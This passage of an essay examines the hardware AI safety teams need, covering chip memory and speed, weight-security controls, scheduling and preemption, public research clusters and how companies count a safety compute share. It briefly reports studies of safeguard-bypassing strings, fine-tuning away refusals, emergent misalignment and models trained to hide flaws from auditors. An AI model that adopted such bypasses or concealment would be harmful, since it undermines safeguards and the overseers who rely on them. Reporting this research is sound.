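An interpretability team also needs memory for its tools. Suppose each layer of the model outputs 16,000 numbers per token, and the team wants an autoencoder with 10 million features. That is a realistic size, since OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million. The autoencoder has one set of weights for reading the numbers and another for reconstructing them, so it has 2 × 10 million × 16,000 = 320 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes 5.1 TB of memory, or 64 A100s, for a single layer.

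The choice of chip also affects how long an experiment takes. Recording the model's activity on a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations if the model uses all its parameters for each token. At 30 percent utilisation, 64 V100s would need nearly ten days, and a rack of 72 GB200s would need about ten hours. The V100 estimate is probably optimistic, since the eight servers would have to pass data over a slower network.

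The gap widens if the model has to write long answers one token at a time, as it does in agent tests. On the V100s, each server would hold a stretch of the model's layers, and each token would go through the servers one after another. Only eight chips would be reading weights at any moment, at a combined 7.2 TB/s, so each token would take at least 2 TB ÷ 7.2 TB/s ≈ 0.28 seconds. A test in which the agent writes 100,000 tokens would take almost eight hours. In the GB200 rack, all 72 chips can read at once, and the same test could in theory take about six minutes. Evaluators can recover much of the lost V100 capacity by running many tests at once, but each test would still take almost eight hours.

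Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic and the reading of parameters from memory, so both clusters would run these models faster than estimated here. All the parameters must still fit in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

Compression lets an old cluster hold a larger model. At 4 bits, the trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB and fits on one server with eight A100s, leaving 140 GB free. The A100 has no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it would convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. The team would save memory and time spent reading the weights, but no arithmetic. Compression also changes the model slightly, which is a more serious drawback. For a test of how often the model refuses dangerous requests, the team can compare the two versions on a sample and may find that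 the difference is negligible. For a study of the model's internal numbers, the compressed version counts as a different model. But the safety team ought to study the 4-bit version if that is the one the company serves to customers.

Partial fine-tuning saves even more memory. The most common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. For a trillion-parameter model, a billion additional parameters need 16 GB for training, and the frozen weights stay at 2 TB. The total fits on 26 A100s instead of 200. With the frozen weights at 4 bits, it fits on seven, before any allowance for intermediate results. Partial fine-tuning is enough for many alignment experiments, such as training a model to hide a flaw and then testing whether auditors find it. It isn't enough to find out what the company's own alignment training does to the model if that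 training changes all the weights.

### Work that suits older chips

Most of the interpretability studies described above would work almost as well on older chips. Several used A100s in 2025, when two newer generations were on sale, and the work on Gemma 3 4B was mostly short runs that fit on one chip. A safety team with 1,000 old chips could run hundreds of such jobs at once. If it has many ideas to try and few of them require the company's largest model, it would be better off with those chips than with 50 new ones that it could seldom get.

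Evaluations of small models can also run on old clusters with slow networks, because the chips don't need to exchange data. A thousand V100s, each with its own copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, can run a thousand tests at once.

Researchers can also split a study of a large model between new and old hardware. They can run the model, save its internal numbers, and then train probes on the saved copy. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some fact from those numbers, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, saving the numbers took about 75 H200-hours, and training the probes took several thousand hours on ordinary processors, without AI chips. For the trillion-parameter model, a team could borrow a GB200 rack for a day and then study the saved numbers for months on other hardware.

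Storage and data transfer then become the main difficulty. With 16,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, one layer's activity on a billion tokens takes 32 TB, so 100 layers take 3.2 PB. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes for Gemma Scope. The team also needs a connection to the old cluster and permission to move the data there. Stored activity isn't enough to test whether a feature causes a behaviour, because researchers have to change the numbers while the model is running and see what it does next.

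An older chip lowers the cost of an experiment only if its rent is low enough to make up for its slower speed. An A100 does 32 percent as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as an H100 and reads its memory 61 percent as fast. For training, it therefore gives more work per dollar only if its rent is below about 32 percent of the H100's. For generating text with a small model, the threshold is about 61 percent. For the V100, the thresholds are 13 and 27 percent. If a job is so small that it leaves either chip mostly idle, almost any discount is enough. These thresholds assume similar utilisation and equally good software, which favours the V100.

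Rents move fast enough to change the answer within months, as they did in autumn 2026 for the B200, which is similar to the chips in the GB200. A company that owns its old chips has already paid for them, so its cost of using them is what they could otherwise earn, plus electricity and space.

An old chip can still earn money by serving customers, though at a higher cost than a new one. Nvidia cites tests from April 2026 in which an H100 ran a 120-billion-parameter open model for about 9 cents per million tokens and a B200 did so for about 2 cents. Nvidia sells the newer chip and compared the two with different software, so software may explain part of the gap. If customers pay more than 9 cents per million tokens, the H100 still makes money, so a company that is short of chips gives up revenue by assigning it to safety research.

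A company gives up less by assigning its safety team an older chip than a newer one, and the difference grows with each new generation. Nvidia projects that Rubin will serve a large model at a tenth of the GB200's cost per token. If that is even roughly right, token prices will probably fall until some older chips earn less than their electricity costs, and those chips will become available for research. Even a company with no ill will towards its safety team would therefore tend to give it old hardware. Old chips are a sensible choice for experiments on small models, but a team that has to study the newest model before release needs some of the chips that customers are using, which the company least wants to give up.

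### What OpenAI's oldest cluster may have been

The Superalignment researcher who complained about OpenAI's oldest cluster did not name its chips. OpenAI has published no inventory of its hardware for 2023 or 2024, but some of the hardware it has used is publicly known. The company trained GPT-3 on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the H100 went on sale, so it must have used A100s or something older. In April 2024 Nvidia's chief executive delivered an early H200 server to the company.

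The oldest cluster could therefore have been a V100 cluster from around 2020, if OpenAI still had one in 2023, or an early A100 cluster. Both possibilities are inferences from the chips OpenAI had used before, and no public evidence shows which it was.

The complaint is much more serious if the chips were V100s. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but if it had anywhere near a trillion parameters, running it at 16 bits would have taken dozens of V100s across several servers. V100s also lack BF16 support and would have had slow links between them. OpenAI had presumably written GPT-4's software for newer chips, so someone would have had to adapt it for V100s. FlashAttention-2, released in the same month as the 20 percent promise, required an A100 or newer. The team could have studied small models on V100s, but it would have had great difficulty with the strong models its research plan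 was about.

If the chips were A100s, they were probably the same generation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The cluster could then have run the company's best model at the time, provided the team had enough chips and permission to load the weights there. The complaint would mainly be about speed and quantity. An A100 has about a third of an H100's 16-bit speed, so a team with only A100s would have done about a third as much training as a team with the same number of H100s.

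The team did have access to some chips that could run GPT-4. In June 2024, shortly after disbanding the team, OpenAI published the study with the 16-million-feature autoencoder, and Leike and Sutskever were among its authors. Training that autoencoder required running GPT-4 on a very large amount of text and collecting its internal numbers. This is consistent with the researcher's statement that most of the compute was on the oldest cluster, but it rules out the strongest reading of the complaint, that the team had no chips on which it could study a frontier model.

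V100s would also have become less useful over the four years of the promise, even if none broke. In July 2023 a researcher could easily install the current version of PyTorch on one. By autumn 2026, with almost a year of the promise left, PyTorch's maintainers had stopped publishing new versions for the V100.

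## Where the chips sit and who may use them

A cluster of new chips is useless for studying a company's latest model if security rules keep the model's weights off it. Even where the weights are allowed, a safety team's chips may be spread across several buildings, or the team may lose them every afternoon to a higher-priority job. Researchers outside the companies rarely get the weights of closed models. They work with open models on shared clusters, or query closed models through the same kind of interface that customers use.

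### Security rules and the weights

AI companies guard their weights because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Anthropic also began to limit egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With a low enough limit, stealing the weights would take so long that security staff would probably notice.

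By February 2026, when Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it had controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Its systems also reject requests from networks it hasn't approved, even if the credentials are valid. Partners that run Claude on their own hardware have to provide equivalent protection.

If an old cluster is outside the security perimeter, the company has to install and maintain the same controls there before the safety team can load the current model. It may decide this isn't worthwhile for chips it plans to give up within a year. A university would have to meet the same standard, and few could.

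Egress limits also restrict what researchers can do with a model's output. Anthropic doesn't publish its limit, so suppose a company sets one at 0.77 MB per second, at which the 2 TB of weights of a trillion-parameter model would take thirty days to leave. The table compares this limit with two ordinary network connections, using the same hypothetical model as before, with 16,000 numbers per token at each of 100 layers.

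| What moves | Size | At 100 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | Under the egress limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of a 100,000-token test | 0.4 MB | under a second | under a second | under a second |
| The weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 30 days |
| One layer's activity on a billion tokens | 32 TB | 43 minutes | 7 hours | 16 months |
| All 100 layers' activity | 3.2 PB | 3 days | 30 days | 131 years |

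When nothing limits how much data can leave a cluster, copying a model's weights to a second cluster takes minutes, so distance alone is a weak reason not to keep a copy there. A limit on outgoing data still lets text through freely, but it stops activations, the model's internal numbers, from leaving in useful quantities. A team under such a limit can record activations on new chips and study them on old ones only if both clusters are inside the same security perimeter.

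Isolation may become stricter. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it updates in public. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". If a company's newest model runs only in such an environment, its safety team needs chips there, and extra chips elsewhere won't make up for a shortage.

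### One connected block

When several servers train an 8-billion-parameter model together, they typically combine about 16 GB of gradients after every step. This takes at least 0.08 seconds at 1,600 Gbit/s, a typical speed between servers in an A100 cluster, and at least 13 seconds over a 10 Gbit/s connection between two buildings. A training run repeats this thousands of times. A team with chips in both buildings could still use them for separate small jobs.

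Even in one building, free chips may be too scattered to use. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta, one with about 16,000 A100s and one with about 8,000. A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. It tries to place the parts of a job close together, and it starts the job only when all the chips needed are free at once. If 64 chips are idle but spread across 32 servers, two in each, an experiment that needs eight whole servers has to wait.

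### Permission to change the software

The software that serves customers returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few alternative words. An interpretability researcher must read, and often overwrite, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce that text. Serving software isn't made for this. To save time, it merges steps, so many of these numbers never reach the chip's main memory. It also handles many customers' requests together, so a careless change could spoil other people's answers.

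A safety team needs its own copy of the model, running on slower research software, and enough chips to hold that copy. Borrowing the customer fleet's idle chips at night is much less useful if the team isn't allowed to replace the software on them. That arrangement would suit evaluators, who mostly need the model's text output.

### Quotas, queues and preemption

A company can reserve chips for a team or put everyone's jobs in a shared queue. Reserved chips are convenient for the team but wasteful for the company, because they sit idle when the team isn't using them, so most large clusters use both methods.

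At Meta, each project's quota set a maximum, and a team below its quota could still have to wait. The scheduler ranked waiting jobs by factors including the project's allocation and how long the job had waited. Once a job had run for two hours, a job with higher priority could take its chips, and no job could run for more than seven days. Meta chose the two-hour guarantee so that even the lowest-priority jobs would make some progress.

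When a company says that a team "has" 1,000 chips, it could mean that the chips are reserved for the team, that the team may use at most 1,000, or that it has a place in the queue for them. A reservation can still be efficient if other teams may borrow the idle chips and the team with the reservation can take them back at once. The borrowers' work is then interrupted, so a safety team should want to hold the reservation. Management decides which teams get reservations, and the hardware has little to do with that decision.

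### A ten-day job that loses its chips every day

Suppose a training experiment needs 240 hours on 64 chips, and a higher-priority job takes the chips after every 24 hours of running. If the experiment can't save its progress, it restarts from zero each time, so after ten days of running it has used 15,360 chip-hours and made no lasting progress. Random interruptions would hardly be better. If they averaged one a day, the chance of running for ten days without one would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

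A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state, from which the job can resume. Say that saving one pauses the work for 5 minutes, that restarting takes 15 minutes, and that the job waits two hours for new chips after each interruption. If the team saves too often, it spends its time saving, and if it saves too rarely, it loses more work at each interruption. Kokolis and colleagues give a standard approximation for the best interval:

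interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between interruptions)

Here that is √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes. In each 24-hour stretch, the job spends 15 minutes restarting, spends about 55 minutes saving, and loses an hour of unsaved work on average. This leaves about 21.8 hours of progress, so the job finishes in its eleventh stretch. Including ten waits of two hours, it takes just under twelve days. If it saved only every twelve hours, it would take about fourteen and a half days.

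Daily preemption delays this team's experiment by about two days if its software can save and resume, but the experiment never finishes if it can't. The imaginary safety team lost its chips to customers for half of every day, so its twenty-hour runs never finished. With checkpoints, most of those runs could have finished on their second day.

Saving a job's progress is harder with large models. A full training run on a trillion parameters has about 14 TB of state, and writing that in five minutes requires storage that accepts 47 GB per second. Saving is easier for jobs that only run a model over a collection of texts, because they can write out their results as they go.

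### How often jobs fail or lose their chips

Kokolis and colleagues analysed eleven months of records from the two Meta clusters, covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million A100-hours. On the larger cluster, 10 percent of jobs lost their chips to a job with higher priority, while hardware and other infrastructure failures hit only 0.2 percent. But the failures mostly hit big jobs, so they affected about 19 percent of all chip time.

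| Chips in the job | Average time to failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.7 days | measured |
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours | measured |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | projected |
| 131,072 | 14 minutes | projected |

The figure for 1,024 chips may be too pessimistic. The same study reports 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on the larger cluster, which would mean about 29 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. It also reports around ten hours between failures for jobs on about 4,000 chips. On either figure for 1,024 chips, a ten-day job has almost no chance of finishing without checkpoints. A ten-day job on eight chips has about an 81 percent chance of avoiding a failure.

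Later reports on larger jobs are somewhat better than the projections. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one every 2.6 hours at eight chips per server. That job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on effective training, partly because automatic systems handled most of the restarts. A safety team that borrows a large block for a week may not have such systems.

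Most safety experiments are much smaller, and other people's jobs threaten them more than broken hardware does. On Meta's research clusters, large jobs tended to have high priority and small ones the lowest. More than 90 percent of jobs fitted on one server, but together those jobs used less than 10 percent of the chip time. One 1,024-chip job kept failing and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times in total. These clusters served no customers, so a team that shares chips with a commercial service could fare worse.

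### A cluster of 80 chips for outside researchers

The Center for AI Safety lends a cluster to safety researchers free of charge. Its documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists ten servers with eight 80 GB A100s each and a 1,600 Gbit/s network. An older page on the centre's site still lists 256 A100s. It also says that the centre accepts new outside applicants only if they have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

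Users of the Center for AI Safety's cluster can load any open model, alter the software and record whatever they like. *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* limits each job to 48 hours unless staff approve more, so a ten-day experiment has to run as at least five jobs with checkpoints between them. The scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. Projects with full access have no cap on chip-hours, but the centre warns that chips may be impossible to reserve in the weeks before conference deadlines.

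The centre approves each project in advance and excludes work that improves safety only by making models generally more capable. A company would probably choose a looser definition of safety work for its own safety share.

Eighty A100s are plenty for most recent interpretability studies. But a trillion-parameter open model at 16 bits would occupy four of the cluster's ten servers. Training a set of tools like Gemma Scope, which requires roughly 60,000 H100-hours, would take the entire cluster more than three months.

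The research that the centre lists as supported by the cluster, apparently from when it was larger, has been influential:

- Andy Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. They searched for effective strings of text on open models, which requires the weights, and the strings then worked on closed ones too.
- Pranav Gade and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on retraining Meta's Llama 2 and reduced the rate at which it refused harmful requests to below 1 percent.
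- Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. It needs only the model's answers, so it can work without the weights.

### Public clusters in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Research Resource is much larger. It consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,444 H100s, according to the government notice *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, so researchers must adapt code written specifically for Nvidia chips before running it there. Projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country.

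Under the "Gateway" route, a project can get up to 10,000 chip-hours to use within three months, according to a notice reposted by Startup Networks. That is about ten times the budget of the study on Gemma 3 4B, but less than the 15,360 chip-hours needed for the ten-day job on 64 chips. The government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) page lists a separate open call for access, which closed on 17 July 2026.

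The two machines serve all kinds of AI research, so safety projects compete with other projects for time on them. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an official evaluation that counted 414 projects from 43 universities. Capacity was sufficient during the period evaluated, but the evaluators saw signs that capacity was beginning to limit demand, partly because the government has started to allocate time to start-ups. In April a minister repeated the plan to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

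British safety researchers may get more from a private source before then. In October Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents in Britain, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Researchers will get $50 million of it a year through Nvidia's cloud partners in the country, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026). At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, $50 million pays for about 1,900 chips running all year, more than twenty times the number in the Center for AI Safety's cluster. The actual number will depend on the hourly price Nvidia and its partners set, because the pledge is in dollars.

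The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, giving academics time on government supercomputers and on services that companies had donated. Its first call for projects was about safe and trustworthy AI. The foundation also funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, which keeps large open models running on shared chips and lets researchers read and change the models' internal numbers remotely. Many people can then study one copy of a model that none of them could afford to run alone.

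### Working through a company's interface

Neither country's public clusters hold the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Outsiders usually study those models by sending text through the company's interface and reading the output. The models run on the company's chips, so the researcher needs almost no hardware. Some companies also let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

Access through a fine-tuning interface is enough for a good deal of research on model behaviour. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to train GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team named emergent misalignment. They couldn't examine GPT-4o's internals to find out why, but OpenAI's researchers could, and a few months later they traced much of the effect to a few internal features, one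 of them associated with a "toxic persona".

Safeguards can also interfere with safety tests. Anthropic's filters, for example, block some answers about biological weapons, so a tester may measure the filter instead of the model. In 2025 the company described a system of targeted exemptions for organisations it has vetted, with continued monitoring of their use. It can turn the filters back on if it sees signs of misuse.

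More recently, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outsiders usually have. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent. An embedded evaluator could work inside the security perimeter, where the egress limits would matter much less. The evaluator would still need chips, and Anthropic hasn't promised any in its public description so far.

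### How much open models can replace

Many safety researchers would say they don't need closed models because open ones on modest hardware are good enough, and their record supports them. Zou and colleagues needed open weights to find attacks that worked on GPT-4. After emergent misalignment was discovered, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in open models with as few as half a billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, which a single old chip can run, they also found a direction in the activations that largely controls the misalignment.

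Open models are also not far behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. These results cover only cybersecurity, so they don't show that open and closed models behave alike in other ways, such as when they deceive people.

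The "modest hardware" half of the claim is weaker. The strongest open models fit on a single older server only if they are compressed, and compression is a drawback for interpretability work.

Open models are probably enough for developing methods most of the time, and a company could reasonably fund much of that work at universities. But tests on open models can't show whether a particular closed model is safe to release, because its developer trained it on different data and with different methods. The company can learn what to look for from a study of an open model, but someone still has to check the company's own model. That check may take only a few dozen chips for a week, but they have to be chips on which the unreleased model is allowed to run.

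## Counting the safety share across a mixed fleet

A safety test that used a few dozen chips for a week would be too small to show up in a company's safety share, even if it were the most important safety test of the year. But companies make promises about this share and their critics dispute it, so it matters how they count it. Companies can't simply divide safety chip-hours by total chip-hours, because they run several chip generations side by side and much of their research makes models both safer and more useful. As a result, two honest people with the same records could publish shares that differ by a factor of four.

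### What to decide before dividing

Whoever does the counting has to settle four things:

1. The total, which could be all the company's compute or only its research compute.
2. The period, such as a week, a quarter or a year.
3. The unit, which sets how much an hour on one kind of chip counts against an hour on another.
4. The boundary of safety work.

The rest is arithmetic, with one term in each sum for every kind of chip:

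safety share = sum of (safety chip-hours × weight) ÷ sum of (all chip-hours × weight)

The weight converts an hour on that chip into the chosen unit. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the share of chip-hours.

The safety share depends on which chips are counted in a developer's total. Epoch AI estimates that including the chips cloud partners use to sell access to the developer's models changes the total by around 10 to 25 percent. If those chips add a quarter to the total, a company that gives safety 5 percent of the compute it controls has a share of 4 percent. Leaving idle chips out of the total also makes every share look larger.

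Measuring over a short period can mislead because safety work comes in bursts. Suppose a safety team gets 3 percent of the compute in ten weeks of a quarter and 15 percent in the two weeks before a release, when it tests the new model. Its share for the quarter is 5 percent, but a company that could choose which week to report could publish 3 or 15 percent.

Dean and Larsen want companies to log every research job with its owner, chip type, time window and chip-hours. With that log, an analyst could recalculate the safety share in a few minutes, against any total, over any period and in any unit. They also want companies to publish the ratios they use to convert between chips.

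### H100-equivalents

The usual unit for a mixed fleet is the H100-equivalent. An analyst picks a measure of performance, divides each chip's figure by the H100's, and adds up the results. Epoch AI uses a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. By that measure, each GPU in a GB200 equals 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66.

The weights change if the analyst picks a different measure. The following ones come from the Nvidia specifications given earlier, for the 32 GB V100 and the 80 GB A100:

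| One chip, in H100-equivalents | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 16-bit arithmetic | 0.13 | 0.32 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| By 8-bit arithmetic | not listed | 0.32 (integers only) | 1 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| By memory bandwidth | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| By memory capacity | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

A V100 counts for three times as much by memory capacity as by 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin's weight differs by more than a factor of two depending on whether it is measured by 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI counts an H200 as exactly one H100 because the two do the same arithmetic, but the H200 reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast and will usually generate text faster.

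*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) also defines H100-equivalents by processing performance, which Dean considers most directly relevant to training but still a strong proxy for inference. This measure is reasonable for forecasting the whole industry's compute. It is less suitable for judging the compute of a safety team that mostly generates text in long agent tests, because the speed of that work depends largely on memory bandwidth.

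Compute on chips of unusual design is harder to convert to a common unit. According to *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, operations per second on a chip built to combine larger blocks of numbers at once don't measure the same work as they do on a GPU. Using memory bandwidth instead only partly solves the problem. The usual bandwidth figure describes the connection to separate memory chips, so it doesn't apply to Groq and Cerebras processors, which have memory built in.

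Even a correct conversion to H100-equivalents doesn't show which jobs the chips can run. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 300,000 frontier chips, tightly connected in a few data centres that can host very large training runs. The other has perhaps 50,000 chips in its top tier and makes up the total with huge numbers of weaker ones. Two safety teams with equal H100-equivalents can differ in the same way, and only one may be able to load the company's newest model.

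### One fleet, six shares

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 50,000 A100s with 80 GB of memory each, and gives its safety team 15,000 of the A100s. All the chips run all the time. By 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, the team has

15,000 × 312 = 4.68 million

and the company has

100,000 × 989 + 50,000 × 312 = 114.5 million

so the safety share is about 4.1 percent. The team has 10 percent of the chips. The table adds four other measures. The power figures use Epoch AI's estimates of what a typical server draws per chip, 812.5 watts for an A100 and 1,275 for an H100.

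| What is counted | Safety team | Whole company | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,000 | 150,000 | 10% |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 PB | 12 PB | 10% |
| Server power | 12.2 MW | 168 MW | 7.2% |
| Memory bandwidth | 30 PB/s | 435 PB/s | 6.9% |
| Arithmetic, all at 16 bits (operations per second) | 4.68 × 10¹⁸ | 114.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.1% |
| Arithmetic, H100s at 8 bits and A100s at 16 | 4.68 × 10¹⁸ | 213.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2% |

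If the A100s were the older 40 GB version, the team would have 6 percent of the memory capacity and a little under 6 percent of the bandwidth.

The 2.2 percent figure is fair only if the company's H100s run at 8 bits. Even then, an 8-bit operation isn't worth quite as much as a 16-bit one, because it is less precise. The A100 can also do 8-bit arithmetic, though only on integers, at 624 trillion operations per second. If the safety team and everyone else with A100s can use that format, the share goes back up to 4.1 percent. A critic who quotes 2.2 percent should therefore know which precision each group uses.

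People can also get 2.2 percent by mistake. Nvidia's H100 specifications list 1,979 twice, as the chip's ordinary 8-bit speed and as its 16-bit speed with half the weights set to zero. Someone who compares the second figure with the A100's ordinary 16-bit speed of 312 will get 2.2 percent and believe it is a like-for-like 16-bit comparison.

For a team that trains models, 4.1 percent is probably the best single figure. If the team mainly generates text with small models, 6.9 percent is closer. The share of memory capacity bears on how large a model the team could load, but not on how long an experiment would take. Timing the team's own experiments on both chips would give a better weight than any of these. If they ran half as fast on an A100 as on an H100, the team would have 7,500 H100-equivalents out of 125,000, or 6 percent.

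Power is a convenient measure because companies sometimes disclose it, as OpenAI has done by stating its total compute in gigawatts. But an A100 server draws 64 percent as much power per chip as an H100 server and does only 32 percent as much arithmetic, so a safety share stated in megawatts would make an A100 cluster look twice as useful for training as it is.

The safety share also falls when the company buys new chips for other teams. If it adds 20,000 Rubin chips and leaves the safety team's A100s unchanged, the share by number of chips only falls from 10 to 8.8 percent. By 16-bit arithmetic, it falls from 4.1 to 2.4 percent, and by 8-bit arithmetic, counting integer operations on the A100s, it falls to 1.6 percent.

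All these figures count the chips assigned to the team, which may differ from the chips it used. If failed jobs and preemption leave the safety team's chips in the original fleet working only 60 percent of the time, while the others work 90 percent of the time, the team's 16-bit share of compute used is 2.8 percent. Part of the difference between the assigned and used shares may be because the team had no experiments ready, so a company should report both.

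The company could also report the safety team's share of each chip generation separately. Here the team got 30 percent of the A100s and none of the H100s. These figures need no conversion and don't reveal the size of the fleet, which companies like to keep secret. Readers also learn more from them about what the team can do than from any of the six percentages.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a real figure of this kind. Anthropic published it in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The document covers how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic included compute because it considers it "among the most verifiable inputs to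 the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable. The estimate also excludes the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are filters against misuse.

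Anthropic also warns that the share is a poor measure of its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. The hardware budgets of published interpretability studies support that reasoning, but it is less convincing as a justification for a small share. Researchers who expect a small budget plan small experiments, so the low need for compute may partly result from past allocations.

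The two news reports differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 interprets it as the share of AI-driven research that goes to safety. EconoTimes interprets it as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research, which would not measure safety work. EconoTimes is probably right, because it also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would need this number to set such a limit. Until that is clear, it would be premature to quote 12 percent as a safety share.

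The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it can't be compared directly with a share of everything a company runs. If research took 70 percent of Anthropic's compute that week, safety's share of the whole was

0.06 × 0.70 = 0.042, or 4.2 percent

If research took half of Anthropic's compute, safety work took 3 percent of the total. The 70 percent research share is only an assumption. Epoch AI believes that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, but the company's sales have grown enormously since then, and customers may now use a larger part of the fleet. If a competitor reported that safety work took 5 percent of all its compute, and research made up 70 percent of that total, safety work would take about 7 percent of its research compute. That is more than Anthropic's 6 percent, even though the reported figure is lower.

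One week in July is also a small sample. A large training run that started or ended that week would have changed the percentage, even if the safety researchers had run the same jobs. IT之家 reports that Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says comparisons between companies would need a common method and independent checks. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing such data, and a year of weekly figures would be far more useful than a single week's.

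The choice of unit also affects the safety share in fleets like Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips made up roughly half of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power, and that they do about 23 percent less arithmetic per watt than the rest. If a safety team had 6 percent of such a fleet's power, all of it in Trainium2 chips, it would have about 5.3 percent of the arithmetic. The gap between the two shares is much smaller than in the imaginary fleet of H100s and A100s because the chips are closer in age. For a company with mostly recent hardware, the definition of safety work may affect the share more than the choice of unit does.

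Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented disclosure in which capability research takes 64 percent of a company's compute and other research takes 4. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and another 2 goes to serving customers whose conversations the company then uses for training. Misuse filters take 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle. At least five safety shares follow from those numbers:

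| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research (4) | All research (68) | 5.9% |
| Other research and misuse filters (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Other research and misuse filters (8) | All compute except idle chips (93) | 8.6% |
| Other research and misuse filters (8) | All research and misuse filters (72) | 11.1% |

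The 5.9 percent figure is the closest in method to Anthropic's 6 percent. Even this figure may overstate the company's safety share, because it includes "other research", defined as research with minimal effects on capabilities, some of which may be unrelated to safety.

### Where safety work ends

The most careful attempt to draw the boundary starts from the other side. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want governments or companies to limit the compute that goes into making AI more capable. For this they need a rule that says which work falls under the limit. Three requirements guide them:

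- Cutting the compute for capabilities activities substantially should slow AI progress substantially.
- This should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the limit.
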